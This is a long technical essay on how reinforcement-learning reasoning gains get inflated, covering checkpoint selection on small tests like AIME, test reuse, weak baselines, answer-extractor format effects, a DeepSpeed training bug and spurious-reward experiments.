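Suppose a training run leaves ten saved checkpoints that are all equally good, and someone scores each of them once on AIME'24. Take the evaluation noise to be 4.8 points, the standard deviation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found for a small reasoning model. Some of the ten scores will be above the true accuracy and some below, but the highest will almost always be above it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of $m$ scores exceeds the true accuracy by an average of $e_m$ standard deviations, where

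$$e_m = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, m \, \varphi(x)\, \Phi(x)^{m-1}\, dx$$

$\varphi(x)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of the area under the curve to the left of $x$. For ten scores, $e_m$ is 1.54, so the best checkpoint appears 1.54 × 4.8 ≈ 7.4 points better than it is. With avg@32, the noise falls to 0.85 points and the inflation to 1.3 points.

| Scores to choose from | $e_m$ | Inflation, one answer per problem | Inflation, avg@32 |
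|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.7 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.4 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.0 | 2.1 |

The inflation grows slowly after the first few candidates. Going from one score to ten adds more than going from ten to a hundred.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is reasonable when each checkpoint's answers are sampled separately. It also assumes that the checkpoints are equally good, which is usually false. If their true accuracies have a standard deviation of τ and the noise has a standard deviation of σ, a share τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's lead over the average is real. With τ at 2 points and one answer per problem, the best of ten would lead the average by 8.0 points, of which 1.2 are real. With avg@32, it would lead by 3.3 points, of which 2.8 are real. Sampling more answers per problem therefore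 reduces the inflation and also finds a better checkpoint.

"True accuracy" here means accuracy on the same 30 problems. A checkpoint may also happen to do better on those problems than it would on another 30, and sampling more answers doesn't correct for that.

### Checkpoints

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this second kind of luck. They studied 1,038 checkpoints from 75 completed runs, in which models had learned from written solutions instead of by reinforcement learning. The models always took the most likely next token, so there was no sampling noise. The team split the test questions in half at random, picked each run's best checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better than the final one on the half used for picking,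 but only 0.05 points better on the other half, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain was therefore specific to the questions used for picking. On 30 problems, this kind of luck would be about three times as large as on half of MATH-500.

Picking a checkpoint on separate questions removed the inflation but didn't produce a better model. With about 300 validation questions, the chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 0.01 points (interval −0.33 to 0.35). Picking by validation loss, which measures the probability the model assigns to the reference solutions, was 0.70 points worse than keeping the final checkpoint. The best and worst checkpoints in a typical run differed by 3.5 points in accuracy, but a few hundred questions were too few to pick out the better ones.

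Reinforcement learning may be different, because a run can get worse if it goes on too long, and then an earlier checkpoint really is better. The best measurement there comes from *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on where to branch a half-written answer into new continuations so that training can tell which steps helped. The team trained three models on mathematics and on programming, each with two baselines and two new methods, which makes 24 runs. They tested each run every 20 steps and compared three rules for choosing the reported checkpoint:

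- the checkpoint with the best average over the benchmarks, which the main results use
- the best checkpoint for each benchmark separately, so that one row of results can combine three different models
- the checkpoint at a fixed step, the same for all four methods in a comparison

Choosing a checkpoint separately for each benchmark raised the average score over the fixed-step rule by 1.98 points for the baselines and 1.71 for the new methods. It scored 0.52 points higher than choosing one checkpoint by its average score, so the single-checkpoint rule would add about 1.3 points over the fixed-step rule. The paper's wording could also mean that the single-checkpoint rule adds the 1.98 and 1.71 points, and choosing per benchmark adds another 0.52. Either way, the choice of rule changes a score by as much as many papers claim for a new algorithm.

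Noise could account for all of the measured rise. For OLMo-3-7B, one of the models, the mathematics average combines two large benchmarks, with one answer per problem, and AIME'26, with 16 answers per problem. Sampling gives that average a standard deviation of up to 1 point. Each run had about 20 test rounds, and the best score among 20 equally good checkpoints could exceed their true score by up to 1.9 points. Some of the rise may still be real, since a few runs may have declined after their peak.

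According to the same paper, most work on RLVR doesn't specify how checkpoints were chosen, so readers often can't tell whether the scores in a table include this extra point or two.

### When the inflation cancels

If a new method and its baseline both report their best of ten checkpoints, both scores are too high by about the same amount, and the difference between them is roughly right. In the 24 runs, the rule that added 1.98 points to the baselines and 1.71 to the new methods shifted the comparison by only 0.27 points, in the baselines' favor. The best of ten also varies less than a single score, with a standard deviation of 0.59σ rather than σ, so picking the best checkpoint on both sides doesn't make a false lead from evaluation noise more likely.

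Changing the rule for choosing a checkpoint can still erase or reverse a small lead. On OLMo mathematics, one of the two new methods led the other by 1.1 points at their best checkpoints, but both scored 21.2% at the fixed step. For a Qwen model trained on programming, a new method led by 0.4 points under one rule, but a baseline led under another. In mathematics, a new method beat both baselines on all three models under every rule.

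The inflation doesn't cancel out when one method has more scores to choose from. In the OLMo programming comparison, one new method reached its best average of 34.9% at step 520, while the next-best method, whose run stopped at step 440, reached 31.5%. When the team considered only the first 440 steps of every run, the lead shrank from 3.4 points to 1.6. The longer run may have produced a better model, but it also gave the team four more scores to choose from.

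Unequal noise has a similar effect. If the standard deviation of checkpoint scores is 2 points for one method and 1 point for the other, taking the best of ten checkpoints gives the noisier method a 1.5-point advantage, even though both are equally good on average. The bias is worst when a paper compares a new method's best checkpoint with a baseline's final checkpoint, or with a baseline score copied from another paper, because all of the inflation then counts as improvement.

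### Settings, prompts, benchmarks and ideas

Learning rates, clipping limits and the weights of bonus terms are hyperparameters, settings that researchers fix before a run. Testing a new setting requires a new training run, so its score also depends on random variation between runs, which avg@32 doesn't reduce. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points, the best of ten equally good settings will look 1.5 to 3.1 points better than it is, on average. That error is as large as most of the gains reported for new algorithms, and the comparison includes all of it if the baseline was run only once, at its default settings.

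One of the forking methods reads the model's current prediction of the answer, and the team tried reading one, two and four tokens of it. The average scores were 23.3%, 22.8% and 26.8%. Noise probably plays some part, since two tokens did slightly worse than one but four did much better. Reporting only the four-token version would have raised the method's lead over the midpoint baseline from 3.8 points to 7.3. The team ran this test after the main mathematics experiments and kept the one-token results in the main table.

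Changing the prompt or the sampling temperature requires no new training, so a team can try a dozen combinations in an afternoon and probably won't think of them as experiments. Temperature has a large effect on scores, so some of the improvement found this way is real. But that improvement comes from the evaluation settings, and a baseline tested at only one temperature doesn't get the same benefit.

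Researchers also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose two methods are equally good, their measured difference on each of twelve benchmarks has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a paper reports the six that look best for the new method. On average, the new method will lead by 1.5 points on those six. There are usually good reasons for leaving a benchmark out, such as its age or the cost of running it, and readers can't see the missing results. The selection also varies between papers. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* averages three mathematics benchmarks and *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) averages six, but only OlympiadBench appears in both.

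The last selection happens between papers, and no single team is responsible for it. Suppose a hundred teams each try a different change to GRPO. Ten of the changes add 2 points and ninety add nothing. Each team trains its method and GRPO once each, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and publishes if its method leads by at least 2 points. About seven of the useless changes and five of the useful ones would be published, so most of the published methods would do nothing, even though every team reported its experiment accurately. The papers on the five useful changes would report an average gain of 3.1 points instead of 2, because the useful changes that had unlucky runs were not published.

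The proportions are invented, and a higher share of good ideas or more runs per method would improve the outcome. But a reader who sees only the published papers can't tell how many attempts preceded them.

### Protocols that avoid it

Some recent papers choose checkpoints without using test scores. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AIPO*, trained models to consult other models during reinforcement learning. They set aside part of the training data for validation and evaluated every method on it, including the baselines, every ten steps. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best validation score.

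Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, did the same for models that work in a computer's command line, with 54 to 65 validation tasks in each setting. These sets are so small that the choice among similar checkpoints is close to random: one attempt at each of 54 tasks gives a score with a standard deviation of up to 6.8 points. A noisy validation score may lead to a mediocre checkpoint, but it can't inflate that checkpoint's test score. In one setting, the GRPO checkpoint chosen this way scored 11.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, below the 15.3% of the model it was trained from. Choosing by the benchmark score would probably have hidden some of that decline.

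In their study of which training problems to use, Ellison and colleagues saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training, averaged the scores of every five consecutive checkpoints, and reported the highest average. This still uses test scores to choose which result to report, but it inflates the score much less. With ten equally good checkpoints and independent noise, the best five-checkpoint average is 0.36 standard deviations too high, compared with 1.54 for the best single checkpoint.

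They also reported the plain average over all checkpoints, which involves no selection. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, their method beat GRPO with uniformly drawn problems by 1.8 points on the best window (39.5% against 37.7%) and by 2.4 points on the plain average (36.8% against 34.4%), so selection didn't create this lead. But faster learning also raises the plain average, so it isn't purely a measure of how good the final model is.

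### Reusing a test for years

Research teams usually look at a score, change the method and test it again on the same problems, rather than selecting from a fixed list of candidates as assumed so far. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) call this reuse of test data adaptive, because each new attempt depends on earlier results. Their examples include tuning hyperparameters, choosing when to stop training, and the decisions an analyst makes along the way.

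With a fixed list of $k$ models and a test of $n$ problems, the probability that any score is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

For a given level of confidence, the possible error grows only with the square root of log *k*, where *k* is the number of models tested, so the error stays small on a large test even with a huge number of models. This guarantee fails when the choice of which models to test depends on earlier scores.

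As an extreme example, suppose someone submits 100 sets of random guesses to a test of 500 true-or-false questions. The best set will score about 56%. Each score also gives a little information about the correct answers, so if the guesser reverses the answers in every set that scored below half and then takes a majority vote across all 100 sets, the combined answers will score about 64%.

Nobody develops a reinforcement learning algorithm this way, and researchers usually act on much cruder feedback. Dwork and colleagues show that crude feedback limits overfitting. If a team learns only "better" or "worse" on ten occasions, there are at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 methods it could end up with, and the formula holds with *k* = 1,024. At 95% confidence, the final score is then within 1 point of the truth on a test of 50,000 items, within 10 points on 500 problems, and within 42 points on 30. These are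 worst-case limits, and the actual errors should be much smaller, but the limit for 30 problems is too loose to be useful.

The two best-known remedies both restrict what the researcher sees. In Thresholdout, which Dwork and colleagues propose, the researcher can use the test set only through an algorithm that compares each test result with the corresponding training result. If the two are close, the researcher learns only that they are close. Otherwise, the researcher sees the test result with noise added. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a similar rule for competition leaderboards. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best.

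Neither remedy would be much use for AIME'24. The answers are public, so nobody can control access to them. If the margin had to be statistically significant, a Ladder with one answer per problem would not report any improvement smaller than about 16 points.

### Does the evidence from larger tests carry over?

Evidence from heavily used tests is much more reassuring than the theory. Researchers had compared image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, for most of a decade. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 points less accurate on it, but their ranking stayed nearly the same, and gains on the old test were at least as large on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images.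 If reuse of the old test had caused it, the newest models should have lost the most, since their designers had seen the most earlier results.

Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle. Entrants see their scores on one part of the test throughout the competition, and their scores on a hidden part decide the result. The study found little sign that entrants had overfitted the first part. Blum and Hardt had earlier found the same in one Kaggle competition, where the differences between scores on the two parts were mostly within the range expected from chance.

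Some of the reasons for these results also apply to reinforcement learning. Log *k* grows slowly, so overfitting increases by much less than a hundredfold when a thousand papers use the same benchmark instead of ten. Models trained from one base on the same data also tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so one of them is less likely to fit the test by accident.

But the size of the test matters far more than the number of attempts. Blum and Hardt prove that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below a constant times $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$, where $k$ is the number of attempts and $n$ is the size of the test. For the same number of attempts, this limit is about 41 times higher with 30 problems than with the 50,000 images of the ImageNet test. The ImageNet models also spanned more than 20 points of accuracy, while the choice of test images gives a score a standard deviation of about 0.2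 points, so their ranking would have been hard to change. RLVR methods typically differ by one to three points, which is less than the noise on AIME.

A ranking on 30 problems is unreliable even if nobody has reused them. Suppose one method is truly 2 points better than another on problems of AIME difficulty, and the two methods' chances of success correlate at 0.9 across problems. On a fresh set of 30, the worse method would score higher about a quarter of the time, no matter how many answers each model gave per problem. Each new AIME lets researchers repeat the ImageNet experiment on reinforcement learning methods, but one year's problems can reliably reveal only large reversals.

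## Baselines that are scored or trained too weakly

A gain is the difference between two scores, so a baseline that scores too low creates one as easily as a better method does. Researchers may score the baseline badly, so that it gets no credit for problems it can solve, or train it badly, so that it really is worse than a competently trained version would be. Scoring faults are easy to check because anyone who has the model's answers can score them again, but finding a training fault usually requires repeating the training.

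Many papers use the base model itself as the baseline, and it is easy to underestimate a base model's accuracy. The model may exceed the length limit or state its answer in an unexpected place, and the best prompt differs from model to model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions lost accuracy when the prompt left out their chat template, the standard text that separates the user's question from the model's reply. But the Qwen2.5-Math base models may do better without one.

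Reinforcement learning fixes many of these problems as a side effect. The run uses one prompt, one length limit and one checker, and it rewards outputs that score well under them. If researchers then test with the same prompt and checker, they are comparing a model trained with them for hundreds of steps to a base model that wasn't.

### Low scores for untrained models

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers in their essay *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025). The seven include a paper on training with a single example, three on rewarding a model for its own confidence, and *Spurious Rewards*. Most reported a score for the model before training that was well below the one in Qwen's releases or in Hochlehnert and colleagues' evaluation. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model did in those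 other sources.

The essay suggests several causes: the wrong answer format, poor answer extraction, an unsuitable temperature, a different length limit, and a prompt without worked examples. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) adds that papers may give the trained model a larger evaluation budget than the baseline, and that training may turn abstentions into confident answers.

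*Spurious Rewards* reports a lower MATH-500 score for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B than three other papers do, at about 49%. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%, and the papers on Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, two other training methods, report 64.8% and 63.6%. In *Spurious Rewards*, training on correct rewards added 28.8 points, bringing the model to about 78%. Measured from 64%, that gain would be about 14 points, and the 21.4-point gain from random rewards would be about 6.

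But this subtraction takes its two numbers from different setups. The trained model scored 78% in the setup where the base model scored 49%, and a better setup might have raised the trained model's score too. The gain would still be 28.8 points if both scores rose by the same amount, but most of it would disappear if training had mainly taught the model what a better prompt would have supplied. The published numbers don't show which would happen.

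Readers raised this objection soon after the essay appeared. One also pointed out that Qwen's report gives the base model only 55.4%, which makes 49% look believable. The writers replied that the 55.4% is for the full MATH test, not MATH-500. They agreed that someone should ideally rescore every model in one setup, but as far as they knew, the papers' trained models weren't public. In the essay, they ask researchers to release the models and the individual answers behind each score with future papers.

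They also concede that it isn't quite fair to compare a trained model that saw no examples with a base model that saw a few. But they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat adding examples to the prompt, which requires no training. That seems right as a minimum standard. Still, the essay shows only that the seven papers provide too little evidence for the size of their gains, not that the gains are false.

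Hochlehnert and colleagues scored three other models trained from the same base, using the setup that gave the base model 64.3% on MATH-500. SimpleRL-Zoo reached 76.9%, LIMR 76.5% and Oat-Zero 79.4%. These results suggest that a properly measured gain is about 12 to 15 points, which is far larger than the evaluation noise but about half of the 28.8 points reported in *Spurious Rewards*. Reinforcement learning did raise this model's score, though Qwen's own instruction-tuned version does better than all three, at 82.9%.

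Even a standardized setup can underestimate a base model's ability. In the same evaluation, the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scored 3.3% on MATH-500, while its instruction-tuned version scored 57.5%. The base model probably knew more mathematics than its score suggests. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) found that almost all of the base model's outputs ran to the token limit, at least under Lyu's prompts. Much of the rise from 3.3% to 12.0% with SimpleRL-Zoo training may therefore come from the model learning to end its answers before that limit.

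### When the program misses the answer

An answer extractor is a program that finds the answer in a model's text so that a checker can compare it with the known answer. A strict extractor looks in one place, such as inside the LaTeX command `\boxed{}`, and returns nothing if the answer is elsewhere, even if it is correct. A lenient one falls back on another rule, often taking the last number in the text, which may not be the answer. If a model ends with "so she pays $12 every 7 days" and the answer is 12, this rule returns 7.

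Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, scored the same answers with both kinds. They trained four instruction-tuned models on GSM8K for 100 GRPO steps, with a prompt that asked for the answer after four hash marks. Their strict extractor read only what followed the marks, and their lenient one fell back on the last number. The gain under the strict extractor splits exactly into two parts:

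$$\Delta_{\text{strict}} = (\gamma_{\text{before}} - \gamma_{\text{after}}) + \Delta_{\text{lenient}}$$

Here γ is a model's lenient score minus its strict score, roughly the credit it loses by putting right answers in the wrong place. Qwen2.5-1.5B's strict score rose by 64.3 points, of which 59.7 came from a smaller γ and 4.6 from a higher lenient score.

| Model and prompt | Strict, before | Strict, after | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
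|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default prompt | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4% | 74.5% | 20.1 | 3.9 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default prompt | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B, default prompt | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default prompt | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 |

Rewording the prompt raised the untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B from 11.1% to 54.4%, which is two-thirds of the gain that training had appeared to produce. The gains of 4 or 5 points under lenient scoring are probably real, since a third extractor gave similar figures with intervals that exclude zero. There is no sign that training made Qwen2.5-7B answer more questions correctly.

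The same thing can happen in a small experiment. Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained with GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems, with a reward that counted only answers inside a tag. Its accuracy by that measure rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, but only from 26.5% to 28.2% when the last number in each answer was counted instead. The share of answers with a tag rose from 42% to 89%. This was a single run, but it looks like either a success or almost no change depending only on which extractor is used.

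Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found that a short training run mainly taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to format its answers as the checker required. The patterns of internal activity that training had strengthened mostly corresponded to formatting, such as step breaks and the marks around an answer. Adding those patterns to the untrained model raised its strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Longer training may teach a model more than formatting.

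When they continued training for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they interpret as a modest improvement in reasoning. Their percentages all correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 120. If that was the size of the test, the rise is 13 questions, or about 1.8 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. (A standard error is the standard deviation of an estimate, here the difference between the two scores.) The improvement is plausible but not well established.

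Lyu studied released models and a different kind of gain. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, models often also score higher on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, and researchers take this as a sign that the skill transfers. Lyu generated answers from Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version to 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and scored them with extractors copied from public code. The reported effect of training depended on where each extractor looked:

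| Where the extractor looks | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Only in the box | +30.6 points |
| In the box or in a clearly stated answer (Lyu's own) | +9.8 |
| In the box, then for letters in the text | +1.0 |
| For a line beginning "Answer:" | −1.8 |

Every row uses the same stored answers. The base model tended to write "The correct answer is B", while the trained model put B in a box. Lyu notes that even the 9.8-point gain is too large, because Lyu's extractor missed some of the base model's answers.

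Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three such tests, the average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with Lyu's extractor, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format. The figure was 77% when language models read the answers in place of Lyu's extractor. These percentages don't apply directly to published gains, since Lyu chose the prompts and used the box-reading extractors on tests they weren't intended for.

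A large format gain also requires a base model that puts its answers where the extractor doesn't check. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, Lyu found that both the base and the trained models boxed at least 96% of their readable answers, so extractors that read the box missed very little. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with DAPO, format accounted for only 2% of the gain on the multiple-choice tests. *R3L* (2026) compares two answer formats on four untrained models and finds a difference of about 7 points on GSM8K for two Qwen2.5 models, but differences of 2 points or less on most other benchmarks.

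Two RLVR algorithms in the same paper normally share a prompt and a checker, so format probably explains little of the difference between them. It can matter when researchers download an older trained model and test it in a new format. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to box its answers, using five training seeds, and then asked for hash marks instead. The untrained model had followed that request 95% of the time. In four of the five runs, training lowered that rate by 35 to 74 percentage points. A strict extractor would mark many of those models' right answers as wrong, so a new method trained in the requested format would appear to beat them.

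Repeating the training with a reward for format alone can show how much format contributes to the gains. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) reports such a test on synthetic reasoning problems, with the data, model and DAPO recipe unchanged. Rewarding correct answers improved results on other benchmarks, but neither the format reward nor a random one reproduced those gains. In this experiment, at least, learning the answer format did not fully explain the improvement.

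### Rescoring published models

Hochlehnert and colleagues downloaded trained models and scored them in one setup, with suitable templates and settings tuned for each model, instead of only comparing published numbers. Much of this work concerns models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which already reasons at length because it learned from solutions written by a much larger model.

The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10–15% over this starting model on AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench. In the re-evaluation, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME'24 and the starting model 28.7%. Other models did better. The last column below gives each lead in standard errors, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

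| Model | AIME'24, mean of ten seeds | Standard deviation | Lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% | 4.8 | | |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 7.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0% | 5.9 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7% | 5.5 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 4.3 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 6.6 | 8.3 | 3.2 |

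The paper's opening figure compares the improvements with the spread of the starting model's scores over different seeds. According to its caption, they "fall entirely within the variance range", which suggests that the methods don't significantly outperform the starting model. But the spread of single scorings is the wrong yardstick for means of ten. For FastCuRL, the standard error of the lead is

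$$\sqrt{\frac{4.8^2 + 4.3^2}{10}} \approx 2.0$$

points, and 7.6 points is about 3.7 times that. A single lucky scoring of the starting model would reach 36.3% about one time in seventeen, but an average of ten scorings would almost never do so.

FastCuRL and DeepScaleR therefore score higher than the starting model on these 30 problems by more than evaluation noise can plausibly explain. STILL-3 probably does too, though a lead of 2.6 standard errors is less convincing when it is one of several comparisons. The evidence for the other four is weak or absent. The paper's discussion is closer to this conclusion than its figure is, since it describes DeepScaleR's improvements as robust and FastCuRL's as modest.

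These standard errors don't account for random variation between training runs or any selection of checkpoints on AIME'24. However, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR also lead by 4.1 and 3.1 points on the much larger OlympiadBench, so their advantage isn't confined to one small test.

### A training bug that affected several papers

All the faults so far concern scoring. A badly trained baseline is harder to notice because its low score accurately reflects the model's performance. The best-documented case comes from *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026).

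The standard way to train a reasoning model has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate written solutions, and reinforcement learning then improves it further. In 2025, several teams proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine the two in a single stage. This is reasonable because written solutions could help with hard problems that the model never solves by itself. The teams' papers reported that these methods beat both SFT alone and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

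Limozin and colleagues traced much of this lead to a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. A GPU can rarely process a whole batch of solutions at once, so the software splits the batch into micro-batches. It computes a gradient for each micro-batch, which gives the direction in which to change every parameter, then adds up the gradients and makes one update. To save GPU memory, DeepSpeed can keep the optimizer, which turns gradients into parameter changes, in the computer's main memory, but must then copy the gradients there.

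A change to DeepSpeed in September 2024 put the copying step in a branch of the code that ran only for the first micro-batch. The GPU kept adding up the later gradients correctly, but the optimizer never received them. With eight micro-batches, seven-eighths of the solutions in each batch would have no effect on the model. The fix moved one line of code, but the bug was hard to notice because nothing crashed and the model still learned from the remaining data. The gradients were too small, which is hard to recognize without a second implementation to compare with.

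A second bug, in a training framework called OpenRLHF, affected how the software averaged the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. SFT should give every token in a batch equal weight. If mini-batch $b$ contains $n_b$ tokens with a total loss of $S_b$, and there are $B$ mini-batches, the correct average and the faulty one are

$$\frac{\sum_b S_b}{\sum_b n_b} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{B}\sum_b \frac{S_b}{n_b}$$

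Suppose one mini-batch has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The correct average is 1.9, but the faulty one is 1.5, because each token in the short mini-batch counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. The two formulas agree when all mini-batches have the same number of tokens, as they do in pretraining, where this code originated.

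To measure each bug's effect, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B three times with each version of the code, on about 46,000 problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge.

| SFT code | Average score | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3% | 0.8 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1% | 0.9 |
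| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4% | 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0% | 0.2 |
| verl, a separate implementation | 53.8% | 0.1 |

Fixing the optimizer adds 5.1 points, about ten standard errors. Fixing the averaging adds 0.8 points on its own and 0.6 after the optimizer fix, but with three runs each, either gain could be due to chance. The repaired code agrees with verl, which is strong evidence that nothing else important was wrong.

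The bug weakened only the SFT side of the published comparisons. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed, while the SFT baseline for LUFFY, one of the first such methods, used the faulty DeepSpeed option. The later Prefix-RFT paper took its baseline scores from LUFFY, so it adds no independent evidence that SFT is weak.

SRFT, the strongest of these methods on mathematics, has a reported lead of 9.0% over methods that apply reinforcement learning directly to the base model, but those methods don't learn from written solutions as SRFT does. SFT does, but the SRFT team trained its SFT baseline with a learning rate ten times lower than LUFFY's and a batch twice as large. Limozin and colleagues averaged 48.3% on six benchmarks when they repeated this SFT training, and 53.8% with their own settings. SRFT's published average on the same benchmarks is 55.9%, so they say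 that better settings cut its lead over SFT from 7.6 points to 2.1. The 7.6-point figure relies on their rerun of the weak baseline, though, and the original lead was 6.2 points if measured against the 49.7% that the SRFT team published for it.

With SFT fixed, Limozin and colleagues ran the full two-stage method. The Qwen scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, and the Llama-3.1-8B scores over five of them.

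| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2% | 33.9% |
| SFT, then 50 steps of reinforcement learning | 55.6% | not reported |
| SFT, then 500 steps of reinforcement learning | 57.0% | 43.7% |
| SRFT (published) | 53.2% | 16.2% |
| HPT (published) | 52.7% | 21.5% |
| Prefix-RFT (published) | 51.8% | 17.0% |

The two-stage method beats the best mixed method by 3.8 points on Qwen and by 22.2 on Llama. Llama's weak initial ability in mathematics can explain the larger gap. Nearly all of its early answers are wrong, so reinforcement learning has few correct ones to reward. After SFT, the Llama model earned about 60% of the possible reward when reinforcement learning began, while LUFFY and another mixed method, ReLIFT, never got above 30%.

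The 3.8-point lead on Qwen is less certain, because the two scores come from different teams' evaluations, as in Chandak and colleagues' comparison. When Limozin and colleagues reran LUFFY, they got 46.3%, which is coincidentally also 3.8 points below the published 50.1%. They ran LUFFY and ReLIFT with one training seed each, so some of the shortfall may be luck. If their evaluation is stricter, SRFT would also score lower in it and the true lead would be larger. If they failed to reproduce LUFFY's training, the shortfall has no bearing on SRFT's score. These doubts don't affect the rise from 48.3% to 54.0%, which comes from repeated runs in a single setup.

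The compute wasn't equal either. The paper says that the two-stage method needs less computation, but its figures support this only for the version with 50 steps of reinforcement learning, which uses 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations compared with 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY. Counted the same way, the 500-step version needs about 14 × 10¹⁹, twice as much as LUFFY. The 50-step version is therefore the fairer comparison, and it beats SRFT's published score by 2.4 points. SRFT still averages higher on the three tests outside mathematics, at 62.5% compared with 59.9% for the 500-step version.

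A mixed method might still help a model that has already had proper SFT, but none of the mixed-policy papers tested that. Limozin and colleagues couldn't confirm how the SFT baselines for ReLIFT and HPT were trained, because the ReLIFT team hasn't released its configuration and the HPT paper doesn't describe its own. They assume both baselines had the same bugs.

Rerunning a rival's method can also create a weak baseline. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) reports that SRFT training kept collapsing in the version included with HPT's public code. It also suggests that a conservative learning rate may have limited the released SRFT model. A collapsed run would have been a weak baseline, and the released model may also be one. The same paper tried two versions of HPT on its 128 written solutions, and SFT alone did better than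 HPT's proposed combination of SFT and reinforcement learning. Researchers may have to tune a rival method as carefully as their own to test it fairly on new data.

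## Base models that already know the task or the test

Even a fair baseline doesn't help much if the base model already has the skill that the benchmark tests, or has seen the answers. Its score may then rise even when the reward gives no information about which answers are right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this by replacing the checker with a coin toss. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under five rewards and kept everything else the same.

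| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The base model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss took longer to work. After 150 steps it had added 15.6 points, compared with 28.8 from rewarding correct answers. Rewarding 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of answers at random also produced large gains. With no rewards, the model didn't change, because every advantage was zero.

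GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, so it penalizes answers that receive no reward. When rewards are random, the penalized answers are correct as often as the rewarded ones. The fact that most rewarded answers are correct therefore doesn't explain why random rewards help.

The effect of spurious rewards depended heavily on the model. Llama models and OLMo 2, a family from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data, gained little from them or got worse, though correct rewards still improved OLMo 2 substantially. The age of the test also mattered. On AIME'24, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME'25, whose problems are newer than the model, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

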